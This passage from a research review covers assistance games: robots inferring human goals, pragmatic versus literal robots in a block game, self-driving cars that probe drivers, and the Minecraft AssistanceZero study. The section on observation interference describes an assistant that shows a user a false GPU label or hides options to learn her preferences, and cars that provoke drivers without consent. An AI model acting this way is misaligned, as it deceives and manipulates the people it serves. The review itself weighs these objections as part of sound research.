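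The hindsight robot takes such risks routinely. When the arm is directly between two goals with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the robot moves toward the more likely one. This does little harm with a joystick, because the person can push back and the robot learns from the push. But a 60% probability would be a poor reason to add blueberries to a pie if the human were about to return. Even with a joystick, correction works only if the robot's list of goals is right. In the feeding study, the camera sometimes misjudged where a bite was, and the hindsight system kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

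Early help can also make the human's choice less informative. Suppose the drinks robot boils the water and then makes tea, because tea is more likely. To have coffee, the human would have to throw the tea away and start again, which lowers her reward by 0.4. Half of the people who prefer coffee would lose 1 by drinking tea, so they make coffee. The other half would lose only 0.2, so they drink the tea, and their choice no longer distinguishes them from people who prefer tea.

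If the robot sees her drink the tea, its belief that she prefers tea should therefore rise only from 0.7 to 0.82. If it treats drinking the tea as a free choice, it will become certain she prefers tea and may keep making tea for someone who would have picked coffee. Her choice between the two tins would have shown which drink she prefers if the robot had stopped after boiling the water.

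## When the human's last move cannot change the robot's mind: a block-building game

If a drinks robot stops after boiling the water, it can learn from what the human chooses next. But it has to learn enough from that choice to act on it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a standard robot doesn't learn enough, even when the human makes her most informative move.

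A human and a robot are building a four-block Tetris shape, and two blocks are already in place. The human adds the third block, either on the side or on top. The robot sees where she put it and adds the fourth. She wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks on the side. The tall shape needs one on the side and one on top, in either order. A correctly placed block is worth 1 and a misplaced one −1.

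| Her block, then the robot's | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out giving it a probability of only 25%.

### Why her best hint is too weak

A literal robot assumes that she chooses as if she were building alone. Someone building the wide shape alone would always put the next block on the side. Someone building the tall shape alone could start with either block, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. If b is the prior probability of the wide shape, a block on the side raises it to

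b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.25, this is 0.40. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the missing block on the side. Either way, they build the tall shape, and she gets 0 instead of 2.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The robot puts its block on the side only if its final belief in the wide shape is above one half, which requires a prior above 1/3. If the prior is lower, no move the human makes can get her the wide shape she wants.

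She can't get past the ceiling by choosing more carefully, because the side is also a perfectly good place to start the tall shape. Lazarski (2026) stresses in *One Step to Alignment* that the ceiling holds however rational the human is. In general, if k moves tie for best under her goal and m moves tie for best under a rival goal, one move can multiply the odds in favour of her goal by m ÷ k, which is 2 here.

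The ceiling applies to a single observation. If she and the robot built the same shape again, a second block on the side would double the odds for the wide shape again, to 4 to 3, and the literal robot would switch to it. A veto would help sooner, because she could stop the robot from adding the wrong block. She has neither a second round nor a veto in this game, and her move affects the robot's choice only as evidence.

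### How the same move comes to identify the goal

The solution is for the robot to expect her to think about how it will react. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this up in four levels:

- The solitary human chooses as if she were building alone.
- The literal robot assumes that she is a solitary human.
- The pedagogic human assumes that the robot is literal, and chooses the move that will lead to the best result with it.
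- The pragmatic robot assumes that she is a pedagogic human.

The pedagogic human needs to predict what the literal robot will do. If it always took the action it thought best, a person who wanted the wide shape would get 0 from either move and would have no reason to prefer one. The paper therefore has her expect a robot that is noisily rational, like the humans in earlier sections. With β = 1 for the robot, it responds to a block on the side by choosing the side 40% of the time. It responds to a block on top by choosing the side 88% of the time. Her expected rewards are then:

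| What she wants | She chooses the side | She chooses the top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

So a pedagogic human puts her block on the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. A pragmatic robot that sees a block on the side can rule out the tall shape, since someone who wanted it would have chosen the top. Its belief in the wide shape rises from 25% to 100%, while a literal robot's rises to 40%. On average, her choice carries 0.81 bits of information about her goal, compared with 0.20 bits when the robot reads it literally.

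These figures assume she always picks the better move. If she is noisily rational with β = 5, a block on the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief to about 86%. With β = 1, the belief reaches only 40%, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

The lower the prior, the more precise the human has to be to change the robot's mind. By the paper's formulas, she needs a β above about 1.7 with a prior of 25%, about 10 with a prior of 10%, and about 270 with a prior of 1%. With a prior of 1%, a block on the side would raise a literal robot's belief only to 2%, which would hardly change what the robot did. Someone who wanted the tall shape would therefore lose just 0.02 by choosing the side, and a noisy person would often choose it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the pragmatic robot as corrigible in one step from any starting belief, meaning that a single human move is enough to correct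 it, but this is true only if the human is perfectly rational.

The pragmatic robot also puts its own block on the side in every case. This completes the wide shape if she chose the side and the tall one if she chose the top. A robot that didn't watch her could do equally well, as long as she knew it would always choose the side. Both shapes need at least one more block on the side, so the robot can supply that one and let her block decide the shape, just as a kitchen robot can prepare the ingredients that two recipes share. The literal robot fails because it skips this shared step to act on its guess. Pragmatic reasoning can lead a robot to the right policy, but in this position the robot doesn't need what it learns from watching her.

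### When one round of reasoning is enough

One round of this reasoning doesn't always produce the best pair of policies. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it does in games they call action-separable, which meet two conditions:

- For every goal, the pedagogic human's best moves are different from her best moves under any other goal.
- These moves cost her nothing. After any of them, the pair can still get as much reward as if the robot had known her goal from the start.

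The proof starts from the fact that a perfectly rational human's move reveals her goal, so the robot can then act as if it had always known it. Since her move doesn't reduce the reward they can get, the pair earn the highest reward possible for that goal, and no other pair of policies can do better. The block game qualifies because they can still earn the full reward of 2 for either shape after her move.

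Checking whether a game qualifies is also easy. The algorithm checks each combination of a goal, a human move and a robot move, and the block game has eight such combinations. This takes about as much computation as planning for a robot that already knows the goal, and far less than solving an assistance game in general.

But the first condition is hard to meet, because it requires at least as many moves as goals. The office-supplies game fails both conditions, since the human had three moves for infinitely many values of θ and sometimes gave up a little reward to teach the robot. In the cooking game with a sandwich and a soup, by contrast, she could signal that she wanted a sandwich by waiting, and still finish on time.

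When one move is best for several goals, it only narrows down the possibilities, and the robot would need further moves to tell those goals apart. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac haven't extended their algorithm to several steps of teaching. They also leave open whether there is a way to reach the same solution without working through the levels one by one.

### An earlier version in the kitchen

The idea of pairing a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot in an assistance game goes back to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), whose first author also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The 2017 paper draws on research into how people teach each other, in which a teacher chooses examples by considering what the learner will conclude from them, and the learner interprets the examples with that in mind.

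This can lead to an endless regress, in which she has to consider what the robot believes about what she believes, and so on. Fisac and colleagues avoid it by looking for a way of choosing actions and a way of interpreting them that each make sense given the other. They calculate both for the last step and work backwards. The human is noisily rational throughout, and the value of each of her actions includes its effect on the robot's belief. She has no separate wish to be understood, so she teaches only as far as it helps with the task.

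In their example, the human wants soup but the robot initially thinks she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, while soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do. When she waits on her second turn, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because she would have added spinach to a salad. A literal robot sees the same actions but does not infer this.

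They also simulated a version with four recipes and compared pragmatic robots and pedagogic humans with literal robots and humans who ignored what the robot might learn. The table gives the probability of making the right dish.

| Human's rationality | Literal robot, human who doesn't teach | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
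| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

As in the block game, teaching helps little if the human is very noisy. With β = 2.5, though, the teaching pair do about as well as a pair whose human is perfectly rational but doesn't teach.

A game may have more than one consistent pair. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Pressing red for blue and blue for red works just as well if both the human and the robot expect it, like the perverse code in the office-supplies game. People tend to settle on the more natural convention, and the 2017 method needs an extra rule to do the same. The 2026 method has such a rule built in, because it starts from how a human would act alone. Someone building alone would place a block on the side more often for the wide shape than for the tall one, so a block on the side comes to mean the wide shape.

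### When she isn't teaching

Each of these robots was paired with the kind of human it expected. Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. In their example, a robot watches a person walk along a pavement and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If it is, someone who isn't teaching will use the grass half the time, and someone who is teaching will always use it. When the person stays on the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, concludes that the grass may be off limits. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is, concludes that it definitely is off limits. If she was just walking to her destination, the pragmatic robot's certainty is unjustified.

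They prove that in any game where both players get the same reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. A pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot
2. A pedagogic human and a literal robot
3. A human who doesn't teach and a literal robot
4. A human who doesn't teach and a pragmatic robot

A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is designed to be her best partner. With a literal robot, she does at least as well as a human who doesn't teach, because she has improved her behaviour for that robot. A human who doesn't teach does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is her best partner. So a robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than one that wrongly assumes its human is teaching.

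The block game follows this ranking. The table shows the average reward when everyone is perfectly rational and the robot's prior is accurate, meaning that 25% or 10% of people do want the wide shape.

| Pair | 25% want the wide shape | 10% want the wide shape |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches, the robot is pragmatic | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| She teaches, the robot is literal | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| She doesn't teach, the robot is literal | 1.50 | 1.80 |
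| She doesn't teach, the robot is pragmatic | 1.25 | 1.10 |

The pragmatic robot fails people who want the tall shape and happen to start on the side, because it is certain that they want the wide one. So which robot is better on average depends on how many people teach. If 25% of people want the wide shape, the pragmatic robot is better when more than a third of people teach. If only 10% want it, the pragmatic robot is better only when more than 78% teach.

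### Evidence from real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on real people's behaviour, using the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot had to guess from a person's path which of the three colours were safe, with eight possible answers. The pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one with simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly. With real people who had been asked to teach, it was slightly less accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot was also significantly less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were.

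Part of the explanation is that people differ in how much they teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% followed the teaching model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways the researchers didn't identify.

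Giving the pragmatic robot a more realistic model, which mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour, didn't help it guess people's objectives more accurately, even though the mixture predicted their paths much better than either alone. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting what people will do and inferring what they want are different tasks. Suppose people with one objective often do something that nobody with the other objective ever does. A model that captures how often they do it will predict better, but it won't help the robot infer the objective, because seeing the action once already identifies it. Inference depends on how well the model handles the actions that people take under both objectives.

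In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the same tile paths to new participants, who had to judge which colours were safe. Telling some participants that the demonstrator was trying to show them this made them slightly more accurate, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 1.14. The benefit didn't detectably depend on whether the demonstrator really had been teaching. Seeing a real teaching demonstration helped more, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. So expecting to be taught didn't noticeably harm human observers, though it would harm the pragmatic robot. People may have used the information more cautiously than the robot's formula does.

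A literal robot isn't a safe default either. It usually assumes a Boltzmann human, and Chan and colleagues found that this assumption can badly mislead it about people with other biases. More generally, Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the robot's model of a person can make its inference arbitrarily wrong. They also identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Improving the model is worthwhile when those conditions hold, which isn't guaranteed.

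### Whether it is better to respond too much or too little

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that pragmatic robots respond more to human cues. This is true in the block game, but it also causes the problem Milli and Dragan describe. When the human puts her block on the side, the pragmatic robot responds strongly whether or not she meant it as a cue.

The better argument for the reply is that the pragmatic robot lets a person recover from a mistake. Suppose she wants the tall shape but starts on the side, and the robot completes the wide one. Next time, she can start on top and get the tall shape. Someone who wants the wide shape can't do the same with a literal robot whose prior stays below 1/3, because it builds the tall shape whatever she does.

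The ranking also depends on the robot's prior being accurate. Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 25%, but half of the people it works for want it, and none of them teach. The literal robot earns an average of 1, because it always builds the tall shape. The pragmatic robot earns 1.5, even though it is wrong about how people behave. In this game, the pragmatic robot does better with people who don't teach whenever more than a third of them want the wide shape. If the designer has reason to distrust the prior, as the case for correctable robots assumes, a robot that responds too much may be safer than one that responds too little.

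This still requires people to learn which moves the robot can interpret. Many people do seem to choose the more informative move when it takes no extra effort. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, people moved across a grid to one of three goals. They could reach one goal, in a corner, by going up and then right or right and then up, but the second route looked at first like a route to a different goal. Across the two goals where the route made a difference, people trying to show someone their goal took the more informative route 61% of the time, compared with 35% for people just trying to reach it.

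Malik and colleagues tested people with an actual pragmatic robot, though only on a screen. In their pilot study, 12 people cooked with the pragmatic robot, which expected to be taught, and with another that didn't. The researchers told them which was which. Success rates were similar with two, three or four possible recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one participant said they had tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible each time. This suggests that some people teach without being prompted, but ten of the participants had technical backgrounds and each task lasted only two steps.

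Their simulations suggest that the human's behaviour may matter more than the robot's. With four recipes and a perfectly rational human who taught, a literal robot that expected perfect rationality made the right dish every time, as did the pragmatic robots. With a noisy human who didn't teach, the best literal robot succeeded 48% of the time and the best pragmatic one 41%. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers should try to make robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate assumptions about teaching.

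A robot can also avoid committing to either assumption. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) have the robot estimate both how each person teaches and what she wants. In their example, a person points to one short screw, and the robot then sorts ten screws into short and long. She might have picked any short screw, or the longest one that still counts as short, to show where the boundary is. In simulations with 100,000 users, a robot that considered both possibilities and updated its belief about them made fewer errors than one that always assumed the same strategy. In the long run, this was true even when the robot started with the wrong idea of how common each strategy was.

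The block game can use the same approach. If the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that she is teaching, a block on the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 25% to 69%, which is enough for it to build the right shape. The critical prior falls from 1/3 to 13%. But the robot sees only one move before it has to act, so it can't first find out whether this person teaches. Losey and O'Malley's robot improved its starting estimate by watching the same person repeatedly. They also assume that the way she teaches doesn't depend on what the robot does, but people who find that a robot ignores their hints may stop giving them.

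Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in a simulated version of the block game, with a human who followed the model they had given the robot. Such a test can confirm that the mathematics works, but a human who follows the model can't mislead the robot in the way Milli and Dragan describe. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) warns that such solutions may expect people to reason more strategically than they do. We don't yet know how many real people who wanted the tall shape in the block game would realise that they had to start on top.

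## Setting up choices that reveal what the human wants: driving and hidden observations

In the block game, the robot could not influence the human's options, and neither of her moves could convince a literal robot that she wanted the wide shape. Robots often can influence people's options. If the coffee tin is on a high shelf and the tea is next to the kettle, the human may take tea just to avoid the stepladder. A drinks robot could put both tins on the counter the night before, which would make her choice much better evidence of her taste. The exploring robot in the bandit game also made later choices more informative, but by giving the human experience she lacked. Here she already knows what she wants, and the robot changes the situation in which she chooses.

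### A car that edges into the next lane

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) studies a self-driving car that tries to work out whether another driver is paying attention. The car updates its belief about her hidden state (attentive or distracted) in the same way that a robot in an assistance game updates its belief about θ. This isn't an assistance game, though, because she isn't the car's user and the two have different rewards.

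While an autonomous car stays in its own lane, attentive and distracted drivers in the next lane behave much alike, so the car learns little by watching them. If it edges toward their lane, an attentive driver brakes or speeds up to avoid it, but a distracted driver may carry on as before.

A car that could solve its POMDP exactly would make such moves whenever they were worthwhile, but this takes too much computation. Hindsight optimization, the shortcut used for the robot arm, never gives up reward for information. Sadigh and colleagues instead add information to the reward:

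H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · r_goal

H(b) is the entropy of the car's belief, so the first two terms are the information it gains in one step. The last term is λ times the car's ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions. The car plans a short way ahead, carries out the start of the plan, observes the driver's reaction and plans again.

The car also needs to predict how each kind of driver would react. Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from recorded driving in a simulator, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to model a distracted driver. The car calculates each kind's best response to possible manoeuvres and looks for one that would make them respond differently. Suppose it considers both kinds equally likely, and edging over would make an attentive driver brake 90% of the time and a distracted one 10% of the time. The driver's reaction would then give the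 car an average of 0.53 bits of information about which kind she is, compared with none if both kinds would drive on regardless.

### How the probing car compared with a passive one

The researchers compared this car with a passive one that updated its belief in the same way but planned only for its driving reward. They used three situations, and the car found a different probe in each:

- Beside the driver on a highway, it edged into her lane.
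- In front of her on a highway, it braked.
- At an intersection, it inched forward.

With simulated drivers who followed the car's model, the probing car's belief was more accurate in every case. The passive car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, or the reverse.

Eight people then drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they concentrated on the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. On average, the two cars assigned "attentive" a probability of 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when she was distracted. The probing car assigned a higher probability than the passive car to attentive drivers and a lower one to distracted drivers. Sadigh and colleagues report this difference as a plot and a significance test (p < 0.0001), without separate averages for the two cars. The test statistics are very large for eight people, probably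 because the analysis counted many moments of each drive as separate observations. The difference went in the same direction in all three situations, but it is less certain than the p-value suggests.

When the probing car learned that a human driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed away from the intersection.

### Information the robot can't use

The study measured how well the car identified the driver, but not whether this helped the car make progress. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating her state isn't the final goal and that they chose λ by experiment. The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that probing also improved efficiency.

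An objective that rewards information can make a robot car probe a driver when the answer won't change what it does. Suppose the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and a probe shows for certain which but reduces the driving reward by 0.1. Merging in front of an attentive driver is worth 1, merging in front of a distracted one is worth −5, and staying put is worth 0. Without the probe, the car should stay put. With it, the car can merge only if the driver is attentive, so its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the car has no reason to change lanes, the probe only loses 0.1. But if the objective weights information by λ = 1, the probe scores 1 bit minus 0.1 in both cases. The value of information, which measures how much the probe improves the car's decision, is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

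Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, report a related problem in a cooking task. A robot that used Sadigh and colleagues' method took many actions that didn't suit the meal the human wanted, especially when recipes shared their early steps. Ghose and colleagues' robot looks for critical decision points, states where people with different goals would do different things next. It scores a state by adding up how much the predicted actions differ between each pair of goals, and weighs this score against progress on the task.

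In the drinks example, the difference is zero at the kettle and greatest at the two tins, so if the robot boils the water, she reaches a critical decision point sooner. In simulated and real cooking with up to 30 possible meals, Ghose and colleagues' robot identified the human's goal earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

### Changing what the human sees

A robot can also leave the world as it is and change only what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) studies assistance games in which neither player necessarily sees the whole state of the world. Each player receives an observation, and the robot's actions can affect what the human observes. An action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and earn the same immediate reward but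 give her more information.

In one of their examples, a woman is choosing between two computers, or nodes, in a cluster. Some nodes are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by Intel or AMD. She has a strong preference between GPU and CPU nodes and a weak one between Intel and AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. It will later choose a GPU or CPU node for another of her jobs, and that choice is worth 10 if it matches her preference and 0 otherwise.

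Today both nodes happen to be CPU nodes, one of each brand. Her favourite brand is worth 1 and the other 0. If she simply picks her favourite, the assistant learns her taste in brands but nothing about the preference it needs to know. It can instead make one node look like a GPU node. She then chooses according to her strong preference and reveals it, but she gets her favourite brand only by luck. With even odds on both preferences, the expected rewards are:

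| What the assistant does | Her node today | The later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows both nodes as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Makes one look like a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows both as they are and asks her | 1 | 10 | 11, minus the cost of asking |

The false label loses 0.5 today and gains 5 later. It would not be worthwhile if the later job were worth less than 1.

### When the incentive disappears

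Emmons and colleagues prove several results about when an assistant has a reason to interfere in order to learn her preferences:

- If she plays optimally, it needn't interfere. She could pick the first node to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs", whatever their brands. This also yields 10.5, but they consider it implausible because the two would have to agree on the code beforehand.
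- If she just picks what is best for her now, the incentive can remain, even if the assistant can send her messages. The missing information is hers.
- If both can send each other messages freely, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, even though she still picks what is best for her now.

They also find two reasons to interfere that have nothing to do with learning her preferences. One is that the assistant may know something she doesn't and have no other way to tell her. In their example, she chooses which version of a software package to install, but only the assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, so it hides the ones that won't. If it could send her a message, it wouldn't need to hide them.

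This example only seems to contradict the rule that free information never hurts, because if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, the shortened list tells her more than the full list would. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, and they prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this sense. An assistant with no private information needn't hide anything even by the first, stricter definition. In another example, the assistant turns on error logging so that she can see whether an installation failed before she runs an experiment.

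The other reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command settings is better, and it is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, while the worse one is worth 0. She could learn which is better and by how much from a long manual page, or only which is better from a short summary. With β = 1 in the Boltzmann formula, her expected value is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When she learns from the manual that the better setting is worth only 1, she picks the wrong one 27% of the time. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average, and she is wrong less than 2% of the time. The formula doesn't count the effort of reading a long page, so the summary's advantage depends entirely on her being careless when little is at stake. If β is below about 0.77, the manual gives her the higher expected value.

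### Hiding products from a shopper

The paper's experiment tests these last two reasons, not the use of interference to learn preferences. A shopper chooses among five products. Each product has two qualities, with values drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth the sum of the two. The shopper sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality of some products. The assistant can hide products, and the shopper can't choose a hidden product. Emmons and colleagues simulated 30,000 rounds for each setting, varying how rational the shopper was, how much the assistant knew and how many products it hid.

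The game's rules also give exact averages for the two extremes of rationality. Here the assistant knows the second quality of two products and hides those it expects to be worst.

| Products hidden | She picks at random | She picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The simulations show the same pattern. The assistant should hide all but one product from a very irrational shopper, in effect choosing for her, but hiding too many from a more rational shopper wastes what she knows. The more private information the assistant has, the more products it should hide. If it has none, hiding products only lowers the reward.

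### Probing, asking or waiting

In the cluster example, asking her is better than the false label if asking reduces her reward by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking is reasonable for one decision but cumbersome for many. This argument is stronger when each decision depends on a different preference. If she always prefers the same kind of node, one answer would cover every later job.

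The assistant could also wait until she has a real choice between a GPU and a CPU node. Suppose half of her choices are of this kind, and the assistant schedules a job worth 10 after each choice. If today's choice isn't informative, the assistant will, on average, guess for two jobs and lose 10 in total before it learns her preference. But waiting would lose nothing if no job were due before her next informative choice.

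Recent work on AI assistants models the burden of asking questions in several ways. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty for each question from its expected benefit, and the assistant stops asking when no question's expected benefit exceeds the penalty. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that need the same person's attention, so answering a question about one leaves her less time for the others. An agent can instead search for the information itself, but that takes time it could spend on other work.

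Asking fewer questions can also produce better results. The household agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as an agent trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. In a separate question-answering test where simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the method often found no benefit in asking first. In such cases, the user's response to an ordinary attempt reveals what they want. For example, if someone always complains about being given the wrong drink, a robot can find out whether they want tea by serving it.

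The self-driving car has fewer alternatives. It can't question a stranger in the next lane, and she may never do anything informative if it just drives beside her. But probing can temporarily take the car away from its planned motion, as in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), where a car joining a main road speeds up to see whether another driver will yield. A misjudged probe could also cause a collision, which is why Sadigh and colleagues keep the driving reward in the objective even while the car is testing someone.

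### Whether probing wrongs the person

The objection to these methods is that they use people to get information, often without their knowledge. The other driver has to brake so that the car can learn about her. Sadigh and colleagues say people might not react well to this, and that they didn't test whether people would accept it. They also note that a probe could change what it measures, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive.

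A car's probe could also make the other driver give way. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the other driver takes a car's small probes as a commitment to go first, so she yields. Predicting that she will yield may be enough for the car. But a driver who yields under pressure may react identically to one who is happy to make room, so an assistant trying to learn her preferences could draw the wrong conclusion.

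The cluster assistant raises a different problem because it shows the human something false. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. She is less certain what the nodes are, but not systematically wrong. They also point out that the assistant interferes for her benefit, and suggest telling users when interference occurs and letting them override it.

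This defence is weakest for the false label. If she doesn't know the policy, she may believe that she is getting a GPU node. If she knows it, the method works only as long as enough of the labels are true. Once she learned that most "GPU" nodes were CPU nodes, she would have reason to go back to choosing by brand, and the assistant would no longer learn what the labels were meant to reveal. A warning beside each false label would have the same effect, so the assistant could disclose the practice in general or afterwards, but not at the moment of choice. Putting both tins on the counter doesn't have this problem, because she would still choose the drink she likes even if the robot told her exactly why it had put them there.

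## An assistant that does a quarter of the building: the Minecraft study

Laidlaw and colleagues solved an assistance game with about 10^400 possible objectives, compared with four in the cluster example and fewer than 20 in the earlier work they list. In their game, a human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. Only the human can see the blueprint, and the two can't talk, so the assistant has to work out what to build by watching her.

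### The game and its reward

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. At every step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. People built the houses for an earlier study, and the researchers tested the assistant only on houses it had not seen in training.

The objective θ is the finished house. The edit distance d(s, θ) is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into that house. The reward for a step that leads to state s′ is

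R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

so a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, whoever takes it. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign, but the paper's description of it is clear.)

Over a whole game, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. If the pair finish the house, the undiscounted total is the same however they divided the work and however many mistakes they repaired. Unlike in the drinks example, the human's effort doesn't reduce the reward. The assistant has a reason to help mainly because the discount factor of 0.95 makes blocks count for more the sooner they are in place.

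The same discount factor limits how much the assistant should give up to learn. A block placed 14 steps from now counts about half as much as one placed now, and a block placed 100 steps from now counts less than 1% as much. If watching her now would let the assistant place ten extra correct blocks 100 steps later, those ten together would count for only about 0.06 of a block placed now. So the assistant has a reason to wait for information it can use soon, but hardly any if the information is about a part of the house that they will build much later.

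### Planning around a house it can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that shifts a policy toward actions that have led to more reward, but the resulting assistant barely helped. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The shared reward also depends on what the human does, which makes it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions were good.

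Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning. The building assistant doesn't know which blocks are right or what the human will do next, so its network has to predict both. From the history of play, the network produces four things:

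- a probability for each action the assistant could take, which guides the search
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- for every cell, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human could take next

The search picks an action for the assistant, draws one for the human from the network's predictions, and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses that are possible under those predictions. Then it adds both actions to the history, and the network makes new predictions from it. The simulated human action is part of that history, so it also changes the predicted house. Waiting for the human to place the next block can therefore score well, even though the assistant, unlike the probing car, gets no separate reward for information.

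To reduce random error, the search can score the human's action using the house predicted after she acts, and the assistant's action using the house predicted before it acts. This works because, as in the earlier games, only the human's action is evidence about θ.

The assistant needed memory to help. When the researchers removed the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next, the assistant's contribution fell from 25% of the house to about zero, and the simulated human needed 192 actions instead of 154. This version could still see who had last changed each cell, so the information it lost about earlier moves was mostly their order and timing. It also lost its own earlier reasoning, and the test doesn't show which loss caused the drop.

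### Results with a simulated human

The main comparison uses a simulated human who imitates recorded players and searches ahead for moves that make progress. The table counts only the blocks she placed or broke, not her movements.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts her next action and takes it if confident | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
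| Imitates an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The first of the trained assistants works like a code-completion tool. The second is the same network, trained further on recordings of a skilled player helping people build.

Working alone, the human takes 2.72 actions for each percentage point of the house. With AssistanceZero, she builds 66.6% of it herself in 179 actions, or 2.69 per point. Her actions therefore fall almost exactly in proportion to the share the assistant builds, and she doesn't seem to spend much extra effort on repairs. For a weaker simulated human, who only imitated and didn't search, actions per point rose from 2.82 alone to 2.99 with the assistant, so some of the saving was lost.

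The comparison favours AssistanceZero in two ways. It trained for about eight million steps, while the imitating assistant learned the expert's role from recordings of only nine building sessions. It was also tested with the same simulated human it had trained with.

When this simulated human searches ahead, she assumes that the assistant will do nothing. She doesn't choose moves to teach the assistant, so she isn't pedagogic in the block game's terms, though the recordings she imitates may include some hints that people gave to a human helper. The assistant learned what her actions mean by seeing which houses they led to.

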